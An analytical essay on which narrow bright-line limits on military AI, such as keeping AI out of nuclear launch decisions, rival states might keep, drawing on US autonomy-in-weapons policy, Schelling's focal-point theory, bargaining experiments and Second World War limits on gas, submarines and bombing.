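# Narrow bright-line restrictions on military AI that rival states can accept

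## What is a bright-line restriction on military AI, and what is the alternative?

A week of United Nations talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without opening negotiations on general rules for autonomous weapons (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The day before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

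Governments can limit military uses of artificial intelligence in two broad ways, with bright-line restrictions or with general standards. A bright-line restriction is a rule whose breach an outsider can recognise from one or two plain facts, with little judgement about circumstances. Proposed examples include "no AI decides to use nuclear weapons" and "no autonomous weapon targets people". A general standard names a quality that states must achieve, such as "meaningful" or "appropriate" human control over lethal force, and somebody then has to judge case by case whether they have achieved it. The morally better kind may not be the one that lasts longer between military rivals who have reason to suspect each other of cheating, so a person can favour full human control in principle while expecting only narrow limits to hold.

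### Autonomous weapons and the people around them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This wording follows a US Department of Defense directive of November 2012, whose definition the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out. A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen is not autonomous in this sense, however sophisticated its guidance, because the pilot selected the target. The definition also does not require AI. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, an official noted that not all autonomous weapons would use AI (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

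The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980 to shoot at incoming missiles at very close range. In its manual setting, the radar finds and tracks the missile, a display shows a recommendation to fire, and a sailor presses the button. A human who approves each attack in this way is usually said to be "in the loop". In the automatic setting, the gun fires by itself while the sailor watches and can stop it, which puts the human "on the loop". The navy has the automatic setting because a missile flying at the speed of sound covers its last two kilometres in about six seconds.

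The Harpy, an Israeli attack drone on sale since the 1990s, works with even less supervision. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, for hours if necessary, until its sensor picks up a radar signal of the right type, then dives onto the radar and explodes. Humans are "out of the loop" because nobody approves the particular radar before the drone attacks it.

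These labels describe the moment of attack, but people make decisions well before that. The Harpy's crew chooses the area, the hour and the kind of radar. Defenders of such weapons say those choices already amount to human control. Critics reply that the crew cannot know what will be beside the radar two hours later. Much of the diplomatic argument comes from this disagreement.

The labels also describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. A sailor can change the degree of human involvement in firing the Phalanx by changing a setting, and the gun looks the same afterwards. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the US military also fields some weapons as semi-autonomous, meaning that a human selects the targets, purely as a matter of policy, although the weapons are technically able to act alone. Militaries may already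 have crossed the threshold in combat. Activists say that militaries have used drones able to strike independently in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The distinction between anti-personnel and anti-materiel autonomous weapons also matters for the narrower proposals. An anti-personnel weapon is designed or used to attack people directly. An anti-materiel weapon attacks objects such as missiles, radars, ships or vehicles, whether or not people are inside. The Phalanx and the Harpy are both anti-materiel, even if the Harpy kills the crew of the radar it strikes.

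### Meaningful human control, and one strike

Meaningful human control is the best known of the general standards. Under it, people must understand, direct and be answerable for each use of lethal force. The British advocacy group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, and it spread quickly, perhaps because it is hard to oppose. People still dispute how well an operator must understand the software, how tightly the weapon's use must be limited in area and time, and whether decisions at the planning stage count as control.

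In an invented but ordinary case, a drone circles over a road behind the front. Its software marks a lorry as a rocket launcher and gives the match a score of 87 per cent. An operator thirty kilometres away watches the video for twelve seconds, sees a long shape under a tarpaulin, and approves the strike. The drone dives and destroys the lorry.

Two observers read the same log and disagree about whether the operator had meaningful control. The first concludes that the operator did, because a trained person saw this particular target, could have refused, and is on record as having approved it. The second concludes that the operator did not, because looking at a tarpaulin for twelve seconds gave the operator no information beyond the software's score. The second observer also notes that the operator had approved all thirty-one matches that came up during the shift, and that nobody in the unit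 could have explained why the lorry scored 87 and not 40.

The two observers agree about what happened but disagree about how much understanding is enough, and studying the log for longer would not settle that. If the lorry did carry rockets, the first observer will probably feel vindicated, but what the operator knew did not depend on the cargo. This example also assumes that both observers are honest. Hostile governments will interpret their own strikes generously and their rival's harshly, and the wording allows both interpretations.

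If the question is only whether a person approved the attack before the drone dived, both observers would immediately answer yes. But a rule requiring a person to approve every attack would have allowed this strike without addressing any of the second observer's concerns.

### What US policy requires

The United States has its own general standard, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the circumstances. Judgement over the use of force need not mean hands-on control of the weapon. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

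The directive does put conditions on autonomous weapons. Developers must test them under realistic conditions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in, and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before fielding. Some types are exempt from this review, including weapons under human supervision that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attack. The Phalanx therefore needs no special approval, but an American version of the Harpy would. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

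These are the terms of the version the Pentagon issued on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the rewrite lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty and called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers, also found no radical change from the 2012 version.

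The directive is being revised again. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The deadline fell in early September; in late July, Tan still described the update as pending. Even the definition of a weapon system is in dispute. CSIS would count the whole "kill chain", the software-linked sequence from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan prefers a lighter update of the existing terms. If CSIS's view prevails, an autonomous weapon will no longer always be a distinct object, which would make it harder to restrict with a bright line.

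The directive is weak as a limit that a rival might rely on. Its plain rules concern procedure, such as whether the right officials signed, and the signatures are in American files that no foreign government can inspect. Whether the level of human judgement was appropriate is a matter of opinion. The president can also order a rewrite at any time, as happened in June. These weaknesses do not make the directive bad policy for its own purpose, which is to prevent accidents and unintended attacks by American weapons.

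### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over the same choice, usually in the context of traffic or pollution. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow, is an influential treatment of it. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law prohibits. The lawmaker decides this for a rule before anyone drives, whereas a court decides it for a standard afterwards.

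A rule takes a lot of work to write, because the lawmaker has to investigate and decide in advance what counts as too fast. Drivers and judges can then apply it easily. A standard is easy to write but hard to apply, since each driver must guess what a court would think and each court must work out the answer. Rules therefore tend to work better when the same conduct recurs often, and standards when cases are rare and unlike one another.

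Simple rules also prohibit some acceptable conduct and allow some that is dangerous. A careful driver who speeds on an empty road at noon breaks the limit, while a reckless one doing 50 in fog does not. Kaplow attributed this problem to simplicity rather than to rules as such, because a rule with enough clauses could track the circumstances as closely as any standard. A bright-line restriction can't include all those clauses, because it has to be simple to work. The requirement that a person approve every attack is too narrow when it allows the strike on the lorry, and too broad when it forbids the Phalanx to fire automatically at a missile six seconds away, a use to which very few people object.

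Kaplow was writing about domestic law, where a court can settle disputes. Rival states usually have no such court, or none whose ruling they would accept on a matter this important. This seems to count heavily against standards. If nobody has the authority to decide after the event what "meaningful" requires, each side defines it for itself, and the two definitions diverge. But rules also work less well without a court. A judge can be lenient with the careful driver at noon, while a state that finds a rule absurd in an important case has no one to appeal to and may break it.

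Writing a rule is also harder between states than within one. To agree on a rule, governments must settle the hard cases during negotiations, and each learns which of its own weapons it would lose. A standard lets them postpone that dispute, so negotiators who want a text quickly have a reason to prefer one.

### Five tests for a proposed limit

Brevity alone does not make a limit durable. Five tests bear on whether rivals could keep one.

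1. The limit is conspicuous. Both sides would pick it out from the alternatives without much discussion, and each expects the other to do the same; the economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.
2. It is definable. The parties can state what it forbids in words that engineers and officers on both sides would apply in the same way. "Major military action", in Bessent's account of the Trump–Xi agreement, falls short until somebody defines "major".
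3. It is observable. Each side has some means of noticing a serious breach by the other, if not every time, then often enough and early enough to respond.
4. Its cost is tolerable to both sides. Neither gives up something it believes it needs to win or survive a war, and neither gives up far more than the other.
5. It is hard to erode by small steps. Between keeping the limit and breaking it there is no run of intermediate cases, each only slightly worse than the one before.

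A limit can do well on some of these and fail on the rest. A rule that a person must approve every attack is conspicuous and fairly easy to define, but compliance is very hard to observe, since a Phalanx on manual looks the same from a distance as one on automatic. The rule would also weaken missile defence more than any navy facing modern missiles would accept, so negotiators would have to exempt ship defence. An army would then want the same exemption for tanks under drone attack, and later for the drones that escort the tanks, and it would be difficult to justify exempting the tanks but not the drones.

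## Why would rivals settle on a conspicuous limit without trusting each other?

Enemies sometimes keep to a limit that neither has promised to keep. In the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and the other side did not bomb the port of Pusan or the American bases in Japan. The two sides reached these limits largely through what they did and refrained from doing, a process called tacit bargaining. Thomas Schelling gave the best-known explanation of it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) and developed it further in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In his explanation, rivals can settle on a limit without believing in each other's good faith, as long as each can predict where the other will stop.

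### Coordinating without talking

The simplest case involves no conflict. You and a partner, in separate rooms, each name "heads" or "tails", and you both win a prize if you name the same one. In the table, the first number in each cell is your prize and the second is your partner's.

| | Partner names heads | Partner names tails |
|---|---|---|
| **You name heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You name tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

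The two winning cells are equally good, so the payoffs give nobody a reason to prefer one. People who chose at random would match half the time. When Schelling tried the puzzle on 42 people, 36 named heads. Two people drawn from the 42 would match about three times in four. He also asked people to imagine meeting a stranger in New York with no agreed place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

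These answers were focal points, and people chose them because they expected others to, not because they liked them best. A focal point also works much better when it is the only one of its kind. One of Schelling's maps showed a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one.

### When the two sides want different things

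Rivals disagree about which limit is best, and a small change to the coin game brings that in.

| | B names heads | B names tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A names heads** | A $3, B $2 | nothing |
| **A names tails** | nothing | A $2, B $3 |

Each player now prefers a different side of the coin, and if both hold out for $3, both get nothing. In Schelling's sample, 16 of 22 A players and 15 of 22 B players named heads, although heads gave B the smaller prize. A randomly chosen pair of A and B players would match about 58 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than by chance. The B players who chose heads did so because they expected A to name heads and preferred $2 to nothing.

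A military version of the puzzle had a stronger result. Two commanders each want as much land as possible without a battle. Each must draw the line his troops will occupy without talking to the other. The troops will clash if the lines overlap or leave a wide gap. Fourteen players on each side drew their line exactly along the river on the map. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a clash. The river may have left one commander with much the worse half of the map. He could have argued for a fairer line if the two had been able to talk, but without talking, he had no prospect of the other commander matching any line except the river.

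Schelling thought the same thing happens, less strongly, when rivals do talk. Each side would usually accept any of a range of outcomes rather than no agreement, so each knows the other could concede more. The bargaining stops at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat, though the best argument for that point may be "If not here, where?" A negotiator who lowers his demand from 60 per cent to 50 can stand firm there, but if he drops to 49, his opponent will expect him to keep conceding. Likewise, a retreating army can make a stand at a river because both sides can see why it would stop there.

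All of this depends on a condition that is easy to pass over. Both sides must prefer some limit to none.

### Why "no gas" and not "some gas"

Schelling concluded that tacit limits must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. His main example was poison gas, which the European armies of the Second World War held in stock but did not use against each other in battle. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, only in shells, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made sense, and some might have been fairer to both sides. But any rule allowing some gas, unlike "no gas", would have left each government to guess how much its enemy thought was allowed, where and in what circumstances. It would probably have guessed wrong, and if the first attempt at a limit failed, there might have been no second.

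Schelling applied the argument to nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*, long extracts of which appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If a country may use ten, there is no obvious reason why it may not use eleven, or a hundred. If it may use them only against troops in the field, it is unclear how near the troops may be to a village. Even a single exceptional target, such as a bridge over the Yalu, would make a second easier to justify, and then a third. Schelling granted that a small nuclear bomb might do no more damage than a large load of ordinary explosives, but he thought the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons mattered because everybody believed in it and expected everybody else to.

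Borders, coastlines and lines of latitude work in the same way. The 38th parallel is only a line on a map, but it became a natural place for a stalemate in Korea because everyone knew where it was. The strait between Taiwan and the Chinese mainland made a stable boundary because an army cannot cross water a little at a time without anyone noticing. For a while, the United States sent the French in Indochina equipment but no people. Sending a few soldiers would not have shown how many more would follow.

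A limit of this kind is also fragile, because it rests on each side expecting the other to respect it, and a single breach can destroy that expectation. Schelling thought governments hold back partly because, once they have broken one limit, they can't be sure of finding another in time to stop the war from widening. The same reasoning explains why a limit grows stronger the longer both sides observe it. Because nobody used nuclear weapons in Korea, they could not be treated as ordinary weapons afterwards. Schelling remarked that if Washington had wanted to be free to use them later, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need.

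A written text can help even when nobody can enforce it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed gas in war. In Schelling's account, it gave armies a ready-made agreement that each could keep for as long as the other did, though it did not itself explain why they refrained.

### Two limits on AI, under the same reasoning

Suppose the United States and China each want some limit on AI in their nuclear forces but cannot discuss the details. A planner in either capital could think of several partial limits. Software could be allowed to decide on nuclear use only in retaliation, only once the country's leaders are dead, only for small weapons, or only against military targets. Each has some merit, so a planner who favours one cannot count on the other capital having picked the same one. "No AI decides on nuclear use" is the only candidate without a condition. It also stands out because nuclear weapons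 already have a special status.

If one country let software order a strike in a single narrow case, its rival would have no other obvious limit to fall back on. The rival would have to guess at the next exception and would probably begin preparing its own. Each government therefore has a reason to forgo even a useful exception, as long as it thinks the other would find out. That condition is much harder to meet than it was for gas, because soldiers notice a gas attack at once, but a rival would see no outward sign of a change in launch software.

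The line is also clear only at the final step, when a leader gives the order. Before that, people and machines detect a possible attack, judge whether it is real, and prepare the options. AI can gradually take over more of this work, with no obvious stopping point. A president with a few minutes to act and one option on the screen would still be making the decision, so the limit would be intact, but it might preserve little human control.

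"Appropriate human control" gives the planner no obvious limit to expect the other side to choose. Washington would have to predict how many seconds Beijing thinks an operator needs to examine a target, how many weapons one person may supervise, and how large an area those weapons may search. If the two governments answered separately, their answers would scatter like those of the fifteen commanders who ignored the river. A country that cut its review time from twenty seconds to fifteen would not have crossed a clear line, so its rival would have no more reason to object to that cut than to the previous one or the next.

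A military limit needs to rest on conduct that stands out. Every diplomat in the field knows the general standard, "meaningful human control", and the phrase is a focal point for people drafting resolutions, but two governments can agree on it while their forces do quite different things.

Another of Schelling's puzzles helps explain why careful elaboration does not solve this problem. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without talking, and most of them settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people split the tax evenly, because the extra facts had obscured the obvious answer. He noted that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can obscure it on purpose by finding several definitions for every term. The factors that determine what the Pentagon's directive counts as "appropriate"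 are sensible, but each one makes it harder for a foreign government to predict what American forces will treat as the limit.

### What happens when people play for money

Schelling called his own sample unscientific, but economists have since confirmed his finding on pure coordination in much more careful experiments. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) showed people circles and squares scattered on a grid and had them assign each circle to a square, trying to match a partner they could not talk to. The positions on the grid were their only guide. Players in this and later experiments were very good at finding a shared cue.

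Conspicuous options are much less effective at coordinating people whose interests conflict. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of players try to match by choosing between two options labelled X and Y. When both options paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, enough for two random players to match 64 per cent of the time. When X paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and Y paid the reverse, only 52 per cent chose X. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that coin-tossing would achieve. With gaps of $1 and $5, the expected rates were 46 and 47 per cent.

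Greed explains only part of the failure to coordinate. At the larger gaps, most players chose the option that paid them more, so they failed to match. At the ten-cent gap, the players who would earn more from X chose it *less* often than the others did, and they failed to match there too.

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) used a game closer to a territorial dispute than these choices between bare lists of payments. Two players had marked bases on opposite sides of an on-screen grid, with discs worth money between them. Each player separately claimed discs. If they claimed different ones, both kept what they had claimed, but if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some games one disc lay nearer to each base, and in others the discs were equally far from both. The rules and the money were the same, so any difference in how people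 played came from the layout.

The table shows the share of the available money that pairs could expect to collect in the two-disc games, according to a later review, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020).

| Value of the two discs | One disc nearer to each player | Discs equally far from both |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
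| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Nearness helped a great deal when the discs were equal in value and still helped when they were worth £6 and £5, but it made no significant difference when they were worth £10 and £1. So Schelling's effect persists under a moderate conflict of interest, at least when the situation looks like a division of territory, but disappears when one side would have to accept very little.

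### What unequal payoffs mean for unequal forces

Rivals with different forces and coastlines will almost never gain equally from a limit on weapons, so few limits would form if inequality alone were enough to prevent coordination. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) tests the effect of inequality separately from that of conflict over which outcome to choose. In the game, two players choose where to meet, and one gets more than the other wherever they agree to meet, so they have no reason to disagree about the place. Pairs agreed more often in this game than when the players preferred different outcomes, even when one player stood to get 17 and the other 4. Conflict over which outcome to choose was therefore a larger obstacle than inequality.

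For military AI, this suggests that the competing proposals matter as much as who gains from any one of them. An army short of soldiers might want a limit on the range of autonomous drones, while its larger neighbour would rather ban drones that attack people. Each would then prefer a limit that restricts the other more, and the players did badly in that situation. It is harder to think of an alternative to "no AI decides on nuclear use" that either Washington or Beijing would push for, even if one of them gives up more under that limit.

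Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes improved coordination when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. This gives no support to the idea that the danger of nuclear war would help rivals settle on a limit that favors one side. However, the large prizes were only three times the ordinary ones, so the result is only weak evidence about war.

All these experiments differ greatly from statecraft. The players were mostly individuals who acted once, without communicating, for small sums, whereas governments decide in groups and deal with each other repeatedly. Deciding in groups may make coordination easier. In an experiment by Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng, described in a review by Isoni and colleagues, groups of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did.

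But talking reduces the power of a conspicuous cue. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014), Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues gave players 90 seconds to make claims and counter-claims on the disc grid. The players mostly made sure that no money went to waste, then divided it as equally as they could. Nearness influenced who got the larger share only when several divisions did equally well on both counts. The United States and China talk at least intermittently, so Schelling's argument probably fits a crisis, or a subject their officials avoid, better than it fits a long negotiation.

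### Culture, cheating and the wrong line

Schelling insisted that what people find conspicuous depends on who they are. His respondents were in New Haven, which has a direct railway line to Grand Central, and people from elsewhere might well have named another spot. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing ran a three-option game, also covered in the review by Isoni and colleagues, with players from the United States and India. Indian players were more likely to follow a cue towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more when the cue marked the equal one. If ordinary people differ this much over coloured labels, American and Chinese officials could differ over which uses of AI belong together. They are less likely to differ over a line drawn around nuclear weapons than one drawn around "AI" or "autonomy", because both governments have treated nuclear weapons as a separate class for decades.

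Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. In the coin game, a player who expects the other to name heads wants to name heads too, so nobody gains by cheating. But a country that expects its rival to keep a limit may still do better by secretly breaking it. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler tested whether stating a legal rule changes behaviour when penalties and the rule's legitimacy are held constant. In a property dispute, stating the rule changed behaviour only where the parties had some need to coordinate.

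People do not always take everything they can, though. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) describes a version of the disc game in which a player could never lose money by claiming every disc. Between 35 and 63 per cent of the 100 participants claimed them all, depending on the game, and more than half did so in only 4 of the 24 games. The others mostly claimed a fair share, usually the discs nearest to them. This is more restraint than textbook self-interest would produce, but a defence ministry would not rely on a rival that holds back only about half the time. Schelling explained restraint by reciprocity, arguing that armies refrained from using gas because the enemy could reply with it. A focal point marks which conduct will bring retaliation, but rivals need a separate way to threaten that retaliation and to detect breaches.

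The conspicuous line can also be in the wrong place. Schelling described the outcomes of his games as fairly arbitrary, and he never claimed that focal points are fair or wise. If the greatest danger of AI in nuclear forces comes from faulty warnings, a rule about who gives the order does not address most of that danger. The rule may still be worth having, because a better-placed rule would not restrain anyone if neither side could identify it.

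Historians have lately questioned how far Schelling's ideas suit the rivalry between the United States and China. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (*Texas National Security Review*), Gavin (2026) points out that two of Schelling's recommendations conflict. Schelling recommended stability, in which each side reassures the other that it will not strike first, but also coercion, in which a government deliberately raises the risk of war to frighten its opponent. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he sent President Kennedy a memo proposing that any nuclear strikes be used to signal resolve, with the number of weapons chosen for that purpose. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official of the period, later called this "a mug's game", because if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided to strike first with everything.

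Nitze's objection is very close to Schelling's argument about "some nuclears". Under Schelling's theory of limits, neither side can expect the other to stop at three weapons. The memo is therefore a better argument against Schelling's advice than against his theory.

However, Gavin's distinction between stability and coercion casts doubt on the assumption that both rivals prefer some limit to none. *The Strategy of Conflict* itself acknowledges that one side may avoid agreeing on limits to make the other more afraid of war. A government that relies on such fear might want its rival to suspect that an attack would set off an automatic response. That would give it a reason to leave the role of AI in its nuclear forces unclear, even if there were an obvious limit to settle on.

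## Have clear limits survived past wars better than vague ones?

If Schelling was right, a limit that forbids a weapon outright should outlast one that allows it in some circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient prohibitions on poison to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and its account mostly supports him. Bans on gas, exploding bullets and blinding lasers have largely held, while rules that let states use aircraft and submarines against some targets but not others failed in wartime. However, armed forces have wanted aircraft and submarines far more than exploding bullets, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from clarity.

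### When states want a limit and can make it work

In Scharre and Lamberth's framework, a limit succeeds when states want it and can make it work. They want it when a weapon seems horrible relative to its military value. A weapon may seem horrible because of the wounds it inflicts, because it kills civilians indiscriminately, or because it threatens political order or stability in a crisis. Military value usually counts for more. States have been far more willing to give up gas than nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons cause much more suffering.

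Whether a limit can work depends on how clearly the parties understand what it forbids, whether their forces can obey it, whether each side can notice the other's breaches, and how many states have to join. Formal inspection is not always necessary. The 1922 Washington treaty on battleships did not provide for it, perhaps because governments assumed they could see one another building such large ships. Whether a limit was legally binding made little difference. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, yet the United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without an agreement. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation does more than law to make states observe a limit.

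Some past treaties complicate the claim that clarity is essential. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions look simple because their drafters moved the exceptions into the definitions. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had very complicated rules and still worked, at least for a time. But only two parties had to agree on them, and they covered what each side built and deployed in peacetime. Simplicity probably matters most for rules that soldiers must follow during a war.

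Scharre and Lamberth studied historical attempts to control weapons but gave no rule for deciding which attempts to include. Such a survey omits weapons that nobody tried to limit, presumably including many that every army wanted, and cannot give a meaningful success rate. They also based their list of factors partly on earlier work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who drew on past weapons limits too, so the cases are not an independent test of the factors. Success may also be temporary. In 2022 they counted the landmine ban as largely successful, but five European states have since left it.

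Three limits tested in the Second World War can be compared more closely, because many of the same governments had to decide whether to keep each one.

### Gas, 1915 to 1945

In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. Germany argued that this was lawful because a cylinder is not a projectile. Within eighteen months Germany, Britain and France were all firing gas shells, which plainly breached the agreement, as the political scientist James Morrow recounts in *Order within Anarchy* (2014).

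The 1899 wording was precise only about how the gas was delivered. The legal scholar Eric Posner, in a review titled *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, writes that cooperation can break down because rules are unclear, but that it is hard to make them precise in advance.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap by covering every means of delivery, but it let states keep stocks of gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. For these powers, the protocol was therefore a simple ban on using gas first.

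Britain, France and Germany publicly promised at the start of the Second World War not to use gas, though all of them prepared to use it. The ban came under strain. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas in reply to the flying bombs hitting London, and they advised against it. Germany had nerve gases that the Allies knew almost nothing about and did not use them against the Normandy landings. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari. The gas killed dozens of Allied servicemen, but no gas war followed.

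The same simple rule gave little protection to people who could not retaliate with gas. Italy had ratified the protocol but still used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas in China. Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its camps. The ban held on European battlefields between armies that could retaliate, as Schelling's account of reciprocity would predict, so clarity alone does not explain why it held there.

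The military value of gas is disputed. Scharre and Lamberth consider it useful because even the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their breathing, sight and aim. But an army that attacks with gas has to cross the contaminated ground, and the German army of 1944 still depended heavily on horses, which were vulnerable to gas. Gas was probably useful enough to tempt governments, but not so useful that they expected to lose without it.

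### The submarine rules of 1936

The naval powers restated their rules for submarines in a short protocol signed in London in November 1936, and Germany joined the same month. The rules were unusually exact for a law of war. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers somewhere safe, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was near.

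On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain had orders to follow the rules protecting merchant ships and had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed auxiliary warship. Germany denied responsibility. Over the next months, German commanders removed this protection in stages, from ships that used their radios, ships that sailed without lights, ships that carried guns, and eventually almost any ship near Britain. Britain let its own submarines sink ships on sight in waters off Scandinavia in the spring of 1940. The United States skipped these stages and ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

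The rules required submarine crews to give up the protection of being underwater. A submarine on the surface was slow and fragile, and one hit from a merchant ship's gun could stop it from diving. It had no room for passengers and no spare sailors to take a captured ship into port. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, so a captain who surfaced to give a warning risked an air attack. German officials then argued that a ship that carried a gun or sent such a report had joined the fighting and lost its protection.

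This history counts against the idea that clear rules last, but the protocol was exact about procedure and still permitted some sinkings. An outsider who learned that a submarine had sunk a freighter could not tell whether the attack was allowed without knowing whether the freighter had resisted, where its crew had gone and how rough the sea had been. The protocol was therefore a rather poor bright line. In Schelling's terms, it was a rule of "some submarine attacks", much closer to "some gas" than to "no gas".

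### Bombing cities, 1939 to 1940

The law on aerial bombing was vague from the start. The Hague rules of 1907 prohibited attacks on "undefended" towns, but few large towns in a country at war are undefended. Lawyers drafted a fuller code in 1923, but governments never adopted it. On the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked all sides not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed.

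The promise broke down over about a year. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily in September 1939, and Germany could say that the city was under siege and defended. In the west, both sides were much more careful. British bombers dropped leaflets over German cities and attacked warships, with orders not to risk hitting civilians ashore. In March 1940 a German raid on a British naval base killed a civilian, and Britain replied by bombing a seaplane base. On 14 May, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed more than 800 people. The next day, the British cabinet approved attacks on industry in the Ruhr.

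According to Scharre and Lamberth, Hitler was still holding back from bombing British cities in the summer of 1940 because he feared retaliation. On the night of 24 August, German bombers hit central London, apparently by mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin the following night. Mass German raids on London began on 7 September, and in December British crews deliberately aimed at the centre of Mannheim.

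After Rotterdam, bombing escalated in small steps. Railway yards were military targets, but houses stood beside them, and bombers that flew at night to survive could not hit the yards without hitting the houses. A British government study in 1941 found that only about one in three crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it, so the country being bombed could not tell whether civilians had been hit by accident or as a matter of policy. In *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow argues that the lack of clear law contributed to the spread of bombing.

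A bomber carrying ordinary bombs could hit London through a navigation error, but it could not start a gas war that way because it had no gas to drop.

### Did military culture matter more than the rules?

Gas and bombing fit Schelling's theory fairly well. But *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), by the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, studied the same three limits and reached a different conclusion. It is the strongest evidence against the view that clear rules last.

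Legro first rated how strong each rule was before the war, so that the rating would not depend on whether states later obeyed it. He based the rating on three qualities. *Specificity* is how simply and clearly the rule defines what states may and may not do. *Durability* is how long it has existed and how well it has withstood challenges. *Concordance* is how widely governments accept it, judging by their treaties and diplomacy. If strong rules restrain states, the rules that rated highest should have lasted best. The submarine rules rated strongest, the ban on gas next, and the limits on bombing weakest.

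The limits did not hold up in that order during the war. The submarine rules collapsed first, the weaker limits on bombing lasted somewhat longer in western Europe, and the ban on gas survived.

Legro then tested another explanation, organisational culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. He studied these beliefs through planning papers, regulations, training exercises and officers' recollections. If culture matters most, a service should press to break limits that obstruct its preferred way of fighting and keep other limits even after the enemy has broken them.

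This prediction was much more accurate. The German navy saw submarines as a way to sink merchant ships and soon broke the rules. The British navy thought in terms of battle fleets and expected its submarines to attack warships, so it kept the rules for months after Germany had stopped. Britain's air force had built its case for independence on long-range bombing and wanted to attack German industry, although London was an obvious target for retaliation. Armies on both sides disliked gas, which interfered with the kind of war they had trained for.

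The British and German navies were subject to the same submarine protocol, so its wording can't explain why one broke it before the other. No theory based only on the rule can explain such differences between countries.

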